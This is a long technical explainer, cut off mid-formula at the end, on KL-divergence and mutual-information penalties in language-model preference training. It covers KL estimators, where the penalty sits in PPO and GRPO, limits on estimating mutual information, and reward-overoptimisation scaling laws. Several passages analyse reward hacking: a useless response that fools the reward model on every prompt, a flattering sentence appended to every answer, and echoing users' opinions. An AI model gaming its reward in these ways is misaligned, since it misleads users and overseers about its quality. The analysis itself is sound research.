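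Rate-distortion theory explains the number. The minimum information needed for an error rate D, where D is at most 20%, is the entropy of an 80/20 split minus the entropy of a split into D and 1 − D. Starting from a policy that always answers A, the first small reduction in errors gains 0.72 of reward per nat, and each further reduction gains less per nat. If the penalty is 0.72 or more per nat, always answering A is therefore optimal.

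It does start at β = 0.5, where the optimal prior gives A a probability of 0.894 and the policy is right 98.4% of the time on x₁ and 46.7% on x₂. The table compares these results with a KL penalty under two reference models: one that is right 90% of the time on each prompt and one that answers at random.

| Penalty | β | Correct on x₁ | Correct on x₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
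| KL, random reference | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| KL, reference 90% right | 1 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.5 | 98.4% | 46.7% | 88.1% |
| KL, random reference | 0.5 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| KL, reference 90% right | 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Part of the gap comes from information already in the reference model. A reference that is right 90% of the time already matches answers to prompts, and the policy can keep that matching without incurring a KL penalty. With a reference that lacks this information, the average under the KL penalty at β = 1 drops to 73.1%, below the 80% under the mutual-information penalty. With the same reference at β = 0.5, the averages are equal, but the mutual-information optimum uses less information about the prompt (0.135 nats, compared with 0.219).

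On x₂, though, the difference comes from the shared prior, which favours whichever answer suits the common prompt. Even with a random reference, the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 is right on x₂ 73.1% of the time, while the policy under the mutual-information penalty is never right, so what the reference has learned doesn't explain the difference.

Because the prompts share a prior, the best response to one also depends on how common the others are. If x₂ made up 30% of the data instead of 20%, accuracy on it at β = 1 would rise from 0% to 16.4%. Under a KL penalty, that accuracy would stay the same.

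The effect grows with the variety of the prompts. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts each have a different correct answer. By symmetry, the optimal average gives every answer the same probability, and with a mutual-information penalty at β = 1 the policy is right 0.27% of the time. Reaching 90% accuracy requires β = 0.11. With a KL penalty and a reference that is right 90% of the time, accuracy at β = 1 is still 96.1%. A value of β that suits a narrow set of prompts could therefore make a policy almost always wrong on a broad one.

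In *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, Enami and Kashima (2025) study linear systems with random disturbances and quadratic costs, a standard setting in control theory, and penalise the mutual information between the system's state and the control input. They prove that above a certain penalty weight, the best policy ignores the state and has no randomness, a general counterpart of "always answer A". When the weight is small enough, the best policy is random and depends on the state.

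A stronger entropy bonus makes the policy more random, but under the mutual-information penalty, randomness can rise and then fall as β grows. In the two-prompt example, the policy is almost always correct at very small β, mixes A and B on x₂ at β = 0.5, and gives only A from β = 0.72. The mutual information between prompt and response never increases throughout this range.

### Experiments in games and robot control

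Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the penalty in grid worlds and Atari games, where it lowers the mutual information between the game state and the player's action. Their algorithm, MIRL, uses a running average of the policy's action probabilities as the prior. They mainly compare it with soft Q-learning, which in effect uses a fixed prior that gives all actions equal probability, and also with a baseline that has no regularisation.

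In one grid world, the player has to walk along a 3-by-20 corridor to a goal on the right. The player earns 9 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. MIRL clearly beat both baselines, which fits the theory, since "right" is nearly always the correct action and a learned prior can favour it everywhere. In the other grid world, which is 8 by 8, the player has to go left exactly once. A learned prior could suppress such a rare but necessary action, yet MIRL matched the baselines.

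The Atari test covered 19 games, with 50 million steps of training in each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than that of DQN, the unregularised baseline. It also reached soft Q-learning's final median in about half as many steps.

The results for individual games are less one-sided. When the algorithms were compared using their best snapshots, MIRL came first in 11 games, soft Q-learning in 5 and DQN in 3. Their mean scores were 413%, 389% and 356% respectively. On *Alien*, MIRL scored 40% and DQN 102%.

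MIRL also uses its prior to choose exploratory moves, which alone could explain the gains. To check, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave soft Q-learning the same exploration rule in eight of the games. Its scores improved slightly but stayed below MIRL's, so most of the advantage seems to come from the penalty's effect on the estimated value of actions.

These experiments provide little evidence about how a lasting constraint would work. In the grid worlds, the penalty weight falls steadily during training, and by the end MIRL is close to ordinary Q-learning. In most of the Atari games, the estimated values outweighed the prior, either throughout training or eventually. The penalty mainly helped the policy learn faster. The rewards were also real game scores, not the output of a flawed reward model, so over-optimisation in the sense used for language models could not occur.

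Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the method to simulated robots in an algorithm called MIRACLE. Its penalty reduces mutual information, again between state and action. They compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method at the time, using the same code for both except that SAC's prior was fixed and uniform. They ran each algorithm ten times on each of eight tasks, with a penalty weight equivalent to β = 0.1.

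MIRACLE scored higher than SAC on all the simpler tasks. Results on the harder tasks were mixed, with the largest gain on Ant, a four-legged robot. By the best score reached during training, MIRACLE clearly improved on SAC in five of the eight tasks. Leibfried and Grau-Moya suggest that MIRACLE sometimes fails to help because its prior favours actions close to past ones, which may differ from those that optimisation would otherwise find.

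They also compared the two kinds of prior in a 16-by-16 grid world. Under a very strong penalty, the policy with a uniform prior did no better than random movement, while the policy with a learned prior did as well as a policy can without information about its position. But none of these experiments compared a learned prior with a competent, trained reference model, which is what a KL penalty uses in preference training.

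### Why neither penalty bounds the other

That comparison needs a second identity, because a reference model's responses depend on the prompt. Write π̄_ref for the reference model's average response distribution. Adding and subtracting the two averages gives

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = log [π(y|x) / π̄(y)] + log [π̄(y) / π̄_ref(y)] − log [π_ref(y|x) / π̄_ref(y)]

The last logarithm is the reference model's pointwise mutual information, PMI_ref(x,y). It is positive when the reference gives the response more often after this prompt than it does on average. Averaging over prompts and over the policy's responses gives

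average KL(π || π_ref) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄ || π̄_ref) − average PMI_ref(x,y)

The KL penalty is the mutual-information penalty plus a term that penalises changes to the average response distribution, minus a term that is larger when the model gives responses that the reference model associates with the prompt.

The earlier policy that gives long answers to both the France and refrigerator questions has a KL divergence of 1.204 nats, which is the sum of these terms. Its mutual information is zero, and the change in the average response distribution contributes 0.693 nats. The reference's PMI averages −0.511 over the policy's responses because a long answer to the France question is so unusual under the reference. Subtracting this negative value adds the remaining 0.511 nats.

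If the reference model's outputs don't depend on the prompt, PMI_ref is zero everywhere and the identity reduces to the one for a prompt-independent prior. The mutual information then can't exceed the average KL divergence, so limiting the average KL divergence also limits the mutual information.

That guarantee no longer holds when the reference's responses depend on the prompt. A policy identical to the reference has zero KL divergence but the same mutual information as the reference, which is 0.368 nats in the France and refrigerator example and 6.9 nats for a reference that always gives the right answer to 1,000 equally common prompts with different answers. A policy that always gives the same response has no mutual information, but its KL divergence grows without limit as that response becomes rarer under the reference.

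The same policy can therefore incur a small KL penalty and a large mutual-information penalty. In the two-prompt example, the policy that is right 96.1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.026 nats from the reference, which is right 90% of the time. Its mutual information is 0.366 nats, so at equal β its mutual-information penalty is 14 times its KL penalty.

### One response that fools the reward model everywhere

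A mutual-information penalty does not protect against a response that exploits the reward model on every prompt. Suppose the reward model assigns a useless response H the score h on every prompt. A policy that always outputs H has zero mutual information between prompt and response, so its penalised reward is h at every β.

H doesn't even need to outscore the correct answers. In the two-prompt example, the test for unused responses shows that the optimal policy gives nothing but H when

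h ≥ β log (0.8 exp(1/β) + 0.2)

The threshold is 0.978 at β = 0.1, 0.905 at β = 0.5 and 0.865 at β = 1. A correct answer scores 1, but choosing it requires information about the prompt, while giving H requires none. Raising β lowers the threshold and so favours H, which means that strengthening this penalty in response to reward hacking would make the problem worse.

By comparison, if the reference model gives the correct answer 90% of the time, a wrong answer 9.9% and H 0.1%, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 and h = 0.9 still gives H about 0.1% of the time. To become as likely as the correct answer, H would have to score 6.8 points more than it. This margin grows with β and is only 0.27 at β = 0.04.

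The exploit can be only part of the response. If a policy learns to end every response with the same flattering sentence, its mutual information doesn't change, since deleting the sentence recovers the original response. But the KL divergence rises by 9.2 nats if the reference model is 10,000 times less likely to add the sentence than to stop.

Some exploits do depend on the prompt. A policy that repeats each user's stated opinion produces responses that contain a lot of information about the prompts, so the mutual-information penalty discourages it. The penalty discourages prompt-specific correct answers for the same reason, so any preference for correct answers over repeated opinions must come from the reward.

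### The case for the penalty

The main advantage of a mutual-information penalty is that it needs no trusted reference model. If the reference in the two-prompt example answered B nine times out of ten on both prompts, a KL-penalised policy at β = 1 would be right 23.2% of the time on x₁ and 96.1% on x₂, an average of 37.8%. The mutual-information optimum would still average 80%, because it does not depend on the reference.

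Independence from the reference model is a drawback for language models, because the reference also encodes what fluent text looks like and nothing in the mutual-information objective replaces that information. Training usually starts from a fluent model, which helps in practice, but the optimum doesn't depend on the starting point as long as the initial model gives every response some probability. Developers would also have to estimate π̄, which is difficult when each response is a long string of tokens.

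The penalty's other advantage is that it discards prompt detail that doesn't affect the reward. The formula for π* depends on the prompt only through its rewards, so if each response earns the same reward under two prompts, the optimal policy responds to both in the same way. Suppose the reference is right 90% of the time on one phrasing of a question and 60% on another. A KL penalty at β = 1 brings these accuracies to 96.1% and 80.3%, while a mutual-information penalty removes the gap.

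Arumugam and Van Roy make the general argument for discarding detail, though they lower a different quantity, the information between the true environment and a simplified model of it. An agent may never learn everything about a complex environment, and it can often act well without doing so. A simplified model that drops what doesn't matter can take less time and data to learn. Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, lowering the information between the unknown optimal value function and the agent's action. They found that the weight has to be tuned separately for each problem.

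Enami and Kashima describe how the penalty can protect privacy. If an eavesdropper can see a system's control inputs but not its state, the mutual information between the two measures how much the inputs reveal about the state, and the penalty limits this.

In preference training, a detail in the prompt counts as irrelevant if it doesn't change the reward model's scores. Suppose one user asks for a biscuit recipe and another asks for the same recipe but mentions a nut allergy. If the reward model gives each recipe the same score for both users, the optimal policy under a mutual-information penalty gives them the same mix of recipes, including those with nuts. Under a KL penalty, the policy keeps any adjustment for the allergy that the reference model already makes.

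## How can KL divergence and mutual information be measured on a language model?

KL divergence and mutual information are both averages over every response a model could give, and there are too many responses to list. Sampling largely solves this for KL divergence, because the exact probabilities π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are easy to compute for each sampled response. Mutual information also requires π̄(y), the response's average probability over all prompts, which would take one pass through the model for every prompt.

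### Estimating KL from sampled responses

The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence is to sample responses from the policy, compute log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for each and average the results. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The expected log-ratio under the policy is the KL divergence by definition, so the estimator is unbiased. But Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the log-ratio of a single response can be negative, and so can the average of a small sample.

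John Schulman proposed an alternative in 2020 that is never negative. With u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), it is

u − log u − 1

Here −log u is the log-ratio. The extra term u − 1 averages to zero under the policy, because Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so this estimator is also unbiased. The extra term is high when the log-ratio is low, so their fluctuations partly cancel. Researchers call the log-ratio k1 and Schulman's alternative k3. A third estimator, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio and is biased.

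The toy policy with one long and one short response shows when k3 helps. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5.

| Policy's probability of the long response | True KL | Standard deviation of one k1 reading | Standard deviation of one k3 reading | Average of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.674 | 0.285 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.218 | 15.6 | 0.259 |

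Near the reference model, k3 is 36 times less noisy than k1. At 0.9 it has no advantage, and at 0.999 it is far noisier, because the short response has u = 500 and a k3 value of 493. A sample of 100 responses at 0.999 has a 90% chance of containing no short ones, in which case k3 gives 0.193 and k1 gives 0.692. Amini and colleagues report from their experiments that k3's variance can be unbounded, so it is a poor choice when the policy almost never produces something that the reference model produces often.

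Amini and colleagues' estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds these up. This removes the noise from sampling each token, leaving only the noise from sampling the text before it. The result is unbiased and never noisier than k1. Amini and colleagues say this requires no extra computation, since the models produce these distributions anyway. However, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) note in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that implementations keep only the sampled token's probability because storing the whole distribution takes too much memory.

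### Nats per response and nats per token

A KL divergence of 10 nats over a 200-token response averages 0.05 nats per token. With β = 0.04, a penalty on the total subtracts 0.4 from the reward, while a penalty on the per-token average subtracts 0.002. When papers report "KL" without specifying whether it is per response or per token, their figures can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred.

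Per-token KL and total KL per response can move in opposite directions. If training lengthens responses from 200 to 400 tokens and per-token KL falls from 0.05 to 0.04 nats, total KL rises from 10 to 16 nats. The formula for the optimal policy uses total KL, so that is the figure to compare with β. Per-token KL is useful for comparing responses of different lengths, provided the lengths are also reported.

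### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of KL is enough for monitoring. Training also needs its gradient, the rate at which KL changes with each of the network's parameters. Changing a parameter alters both the estimator's value k on each response and how often the policy gives that response:

gradient of the average of k = average of [∇k + k × ∇log π(y|x)]

PPO usually subtracts β × k from the reward and treats this penalty as a constant when differentiating, which keeps only the second term. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, usually puts the penalty in the loss. The software then differentiates k on each sampled response but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so only the first term remains.

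When the toy policy gives the long response with probability 0.9, the KL divergence rises at a rate of 2.197 nats per unit of probability moved to that response, so a correct penalty should have this gradient.

| Estimator | Average gradient, penalty in the reward | Average gradient, penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.197 | 0 |
| k2 | −1.122 | 2.197 |
| k3 | −2.247 | 4.444 |

When k1 is used in the loss, it adds only noise to the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves this in general, and also that k3 in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π). Developers who use k3 this way are therefore training towards a different optimal policy from that of the objective they wrote down. The estimator k2 is biased, but its gradient in the loss is correct, a result that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives.

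In this example, subtracting k3 from the reward increases the policy's drift from the reference model. Its value is 2.391 for the short response, which the policy produces less often than the reference does, and 0.143 for the long one, which the policy produces more often. The short response therefore gets the larger penalty and becomes even rarer.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β tested, from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better final models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3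 in the loss for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 16% and 4%. However, a forward KL penalty can allow a different amount of drift at the same β. Since smaller values of β also scored better in these tests, part of the gap may come from differences in how tightly the penalties constrained the models.

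The same problem can arise when software computes k3 on a whole response at once, because u can then be very large. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that, in training models that do not write strictly from left to right, using k3 in the loss caused gradient spikes, while k2 stayed stable.

Differentiating a penalty in the loss separately for each token also ignores the token's effect on later ones. An early token can lead to text that is unlikely under the reference model, which raises the KL penalty on the rest of the response. The correct update weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, and k1 in the reward includes this sum.

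GRPO complicates the remedy because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that adding KL to the reward before this step changes the objective. For example, if every response in a group is correct, the penalised rewards differ only because of KL, and dividing by their standard deviation rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. The paper's method instead adds the sum of later log-ratios after the normalisation. In the main large-model test, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, with less drift than penalties in the loss. Shah and colleagues' on-policy tests used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their preference for k1 in the reward may not apply to standard GRPO.

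### Responses sampled from an older policy

Generating text is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy, π_old. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither direction of KL when the tokens come from any source other than the current policy.

Suppose the toy policy gave the long response with probability 0.6 when the batch was generated and now gives it with probability 0.9. Averaging k3 over the old batch gives 0.6 × 0.143 + 0.4 × 2.391 = 1.042 nats, almost three times the true KL of 0.368. Averaging the log-ratio gives −0.291. Weighting each response by π/π_old, which is 1.5 for the long one and 0.25 for the short one, gives the correct average.

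Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty omits this weight, and proposed multiplying each token's k3 by it. The weight also corrects the gradient for a single choice like the one in the toy example. It equals 1 on fresh samples, but its derivative is not zero, so differentiating the product restores the term that is normally missing when the penalty is in the loss. For k3 in the toy example, the two terms are −2.247 and 4.444, which add up to the correct gradient of 2.197.

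The full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a GRPO variant, on competition mathematics. Besides correcting the KL term, the method clips large weights differently and periodically replaces the reference model, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone.

An exact correction for a whole response multiplies the weights of all its tokens. For a 200-token response, the product is about 52 if each token has become 2% more likely and about 0.018 if each has become 2% less likely. Weights this variable would make training very noisy, so developers use token-level weights and accept some bias.

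### Why mutual information is harder

Mutual information between prompt and response is the average of the pointwise mutual information (PMI), log [π(y|x)/π̄(y)], where π̄(y) is the probability of response y averaged over all prompts. For a dataset of 10,000 prompts, computing π̄(y) exactly requires scoring each sampled response after all 10,000 prompts, and repeating this whenever the policy changes.

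Averaging a response's probability over only the prompts in a training batch saves computation, but it gives almost no information about the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of long responses. Suppose an answer about refrigerators has probability e⁻¹⁵⁰ after its own prompt and e⁻⁴⁰⁰ after each of the other 63 prompts in a batch. Its average probability is almost exactly e⁻¹⁵⁰/64, so the estimated PMI is log 64 = 4.16 nats. Any response that is much more likely after its own prompt than after the others would get nearly the same estimate. Leaving its own prompt out of the average raises the estimate to 250 nats. If no other prompt in the full dataset of 10,000 prompts is likely to produce this answer either, the true value is log 10,000 = 9.21 nats.

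Another substitute is π(y|∅), the model's probability of the response when it has no prompt at all. This takes only one extra pass, but it isn't π̄(y). An empty prompt is just one more input, and what the model writes after it need not resemble its average answer to real prompts. By the identity for prompt-independent priors in the previous section,

average of log [π(y|x)/π(y|∅)] = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄ || π(·|∅))

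In the France and refrigerator example, the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If the policy gives a long response with probability 0.2 when there is no prompt, the substitute is 0.591 nats. Subtracting the substitute from the reward still limits mutual information, but training the policy to raise it is riskier, because the policy can increase the substitute by changing only what it writes after an empty prompt.

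*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RMiPO, a method that uses PMI to set the margin in a preference loss. The paper uses Bayes' rule to simplify PMI to a measure of how well the response predicts its prompt. This step is valid when PMI is computed with π̄(y), but not in general when it is computed with π(y|∅).

### Bounds from a trained critic

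Variational bounds on mutual information can be estimated without computing π̄. A second network, the critic, is trained to assign a score T(x,y) to pairs of prompts and responses. Its training data contains matched pairs, in which the response came from that prompt, and mismatched pairs, in which the prompt was drawn at random. The easier it is to tell the two kinds of pair apart, the higher the mutual information must be.

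The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which the estimator MINE maximises with a neural network, is

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log (average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs)

The two sides are equal when T is the PMI plus any constant. With T equal to the PMI, the second average, which contains the exponential, is exactly 1. But when responses are specific to their prompts, nearly all of that average comes from rare mismatched pairs that happen to fit. A sample without such pairs makes the average far too small and the estimate far too high, so the bound can fail on real samples. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) cites work showing that the estimator's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

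InfoNCE controls the variance by turning the task into multiple choice. For each prompt, the critic scores N candidate responses, one of which is the match. The estimate is the average over prompts of

log [exp(T for the match) / ((1/N) × sum of exp(T) over all N candidates)]

The denominator's sum over the N candidates includes the matched pair's term, so the fraction can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log N. With 64 candidates the ceiling is 4.16 nats, and doubling the number of candidates raises it by 0.69 nats. A single preference pair supplies two candidates, so its ceiling is 0.69 nats. Lv and colleagues attribute this ceiling to MINE, but it applies only when the denominator includes the matched pair, as it does in their version for preference pairs.

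The Jensen-Shannon estimator replaces the exponential with log(1 + exp(T)), which grows only about linearly when T is large. Its value is no longer in units of mutual information, so the estimator can be used to raise mutual information but not to measure it. Lv and colleagues compared it with MINE on pairs of correlated random numbers, using one mismatched sample for each matched one. The Jensen-Shannon estimator was not consistently more accurate, but its gradients varied much less. They used it to build MIO, a preference loss meant to raise the mutual information between the policy's responses and those of a hypothetical model that writes the chosen responses. InfoPO is another loss derived from mutual information.

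David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that, whatever critic is used, a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. For example, suppose N sampled responses are all different. They could have come from an enormous pool, but a pool of N² equally likely responses would also produce N different ones about 61% of the time. The smaller pool has entropy 2 log N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the sample can't support a claim much above 2 log N.

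If each token of a 300-token response reveals 0.1 nats about the prompt, the total is 30 nats. By this argument, certifying that total would take at least about 3 million samples, and InfoNCE would need about 10¹³ candidates. With 64 candidates, a policy that responds only to the topic of a prompt and one that responds to every detail could both score close to 4.16 nats. The estimate would barely change if a policy shifted from one behaviour to the other, even though a regulariser may be meant to encourage or prevent that shift.

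The limit applies to lower bounds computed from samples alone. A language model's π(y|x) is known, so its KL divergence to any fixed prior q(y), averaged over prompts, gives an upper bound on the mutual information with no logarithmic ceiling. The bound is tighter when q is closer to π̄, and a good q would be a language model trained on the policy's responses without their prompts.

### What a fair comparison requires

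These measurement problems make it easy to mistake a difference in tightness for a difference in quality. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO under several penalties, all with β = 0.02, and had language models compare the responses with those of an older OpenAI model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.2% of the model's size, and averaged each result over three runs.

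| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KL, estimated with k1 | 46.7% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

Jensen-Shannon divergence has the highest win rate, but training with no penalty also beats the standard KL penalty. A penalty could therefore do well here just by being weak, and checking this would require testing each penalty at a range of β values. The k3 result also conflicts with the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw with k3 in the reward. Sun and colleagues' smaller β probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because k3 in the reward was also unstable at β = 0.005 when Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older policies.

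A fair test would sweep the weight of every penalty, because the same β means something different for each. It would then plot true reward against a common measure of drift to compare methods at equal drift. Amini and colleagues plot average reward against KL when they compare estimators. If the plotted reward is the one used in training, however, the KL penalty has a built-in advantage, because its exact optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, though not necessarily the highest true reward. The test should use the same drift estimator for every penalty, applied to fresh responses to the same prompts. A second measure, such as length, helps to check that the result doesn't depend on measuring drift by KL.

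Reinforcement learning can give different results from identical settings, so experiments need several seeds. Sun and colleagues report standard errors of at most 0.3 points across runs, but their test has only 805 instructions, and the choice of instructions alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. Some of this error cancels when all methods answer the same instructions, so the differences between methods need their own error estimates.

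The judge must also be independent of the training reward, because a second reward model trained on the same preference data may share the first one's errors, such as a bias towards length.

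## How much reward does a given amount of drift buy under a KL penalty?

In experiments, true reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, peaks, and then often falls. A better reward model raises the peak. The KL penalty mostly affects where on this curve training ends, and in theory it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are extreme enough.

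### The first scaling curves

Finding the peak takes many measurements of true reward, and collecting that many human labels is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and tracked both the proxy and true scores while optimising against each proxy.

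They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10 nats.

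With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here *a* sets how fast the reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, so a good fit doesn't establish a mechanism. However, they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

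Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak, and the gain elsewhere can then be written as a share of the peak gain:

| KL relative to its value at the peak | Gain, reinforcement learning | Gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Stopping a reinforcement-learning run at half the ideal KL therefore loses only 5% of the available gain. Developers rarely know the ideal KL, so stopping early is safer than stopping late.

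Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so true reward peaked higher and at a larger KL. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or true reward. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

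They also varied β in one set of PPO runs. True reward depended only on the KL a run had reached, not on β. At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in true reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. A penalised run needs more updates to reach the same KL, which may give it more opportunity to exploit the proxy.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their unpenalised runs were still constrained, because PPO limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions. They also used a reward model in place of human annotators, so the experiment leaves out cases where annotators themselves reward the wrong thing.

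DPO and related methods over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate but do not determine its exact shape. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

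### Why the gain follows a square root

The formula for the KL-optimal policy explains the early part of the curve. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β) moves the whole curve up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the square of the distance between them, measured in standard deviations. Therefore

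gain = σ²/β, KL = σ²/(2β²), and so gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

The first 2 nats of KL can raise the reward by two standard deviations, and the next two standard deviations require another 6 nats. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while an optimal policy would gain 3.44 for the same KL. Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because some of its drift doesn't increase the reward.

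This gain is in proxy reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a fixed share of every gain is in true reward, and that share is half when the variances are equal. True reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore have another cause. They mainly attribute it to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as much longer ones.

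Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped, but without a clean formula. In Aouad and colleagues' model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

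gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The K term comes from the same square-root law as before. The other term holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of them is unlikely to be much more than √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

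If p is 1%, then 3,000 comparisons can support up to 4.1 nats of useful drift and a gain of 2.9 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 8.7 nats and 4.2 standard deviations. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats, so the KL budget should grow only slowly with the dataset.

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true reward best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best fit. For the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly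 better than log M. The general pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The result clearly shows diminishing returns to data, but the design limits what else it shows. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting responses from the reference model, up to about 8 nats for best-of-n, rather than training a policy.

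Their theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimising it raises both rewards equally on average. Further optimisation may stop helping, but it can't lower true reward on average. In practice, true reward falls because real reward models extrapolate badly, which the theory leaves out.

### When the errors have heavy tails

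All these curves assume that very high rewards are extremely rare under the reference model. This assumption fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as exp(−t) or exp(−t/100). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

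Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses that score above it to c/t, where c is the reward to be gained. The relative odds among those responses stay the same, as do the odds among the others. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now score above t. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log [(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

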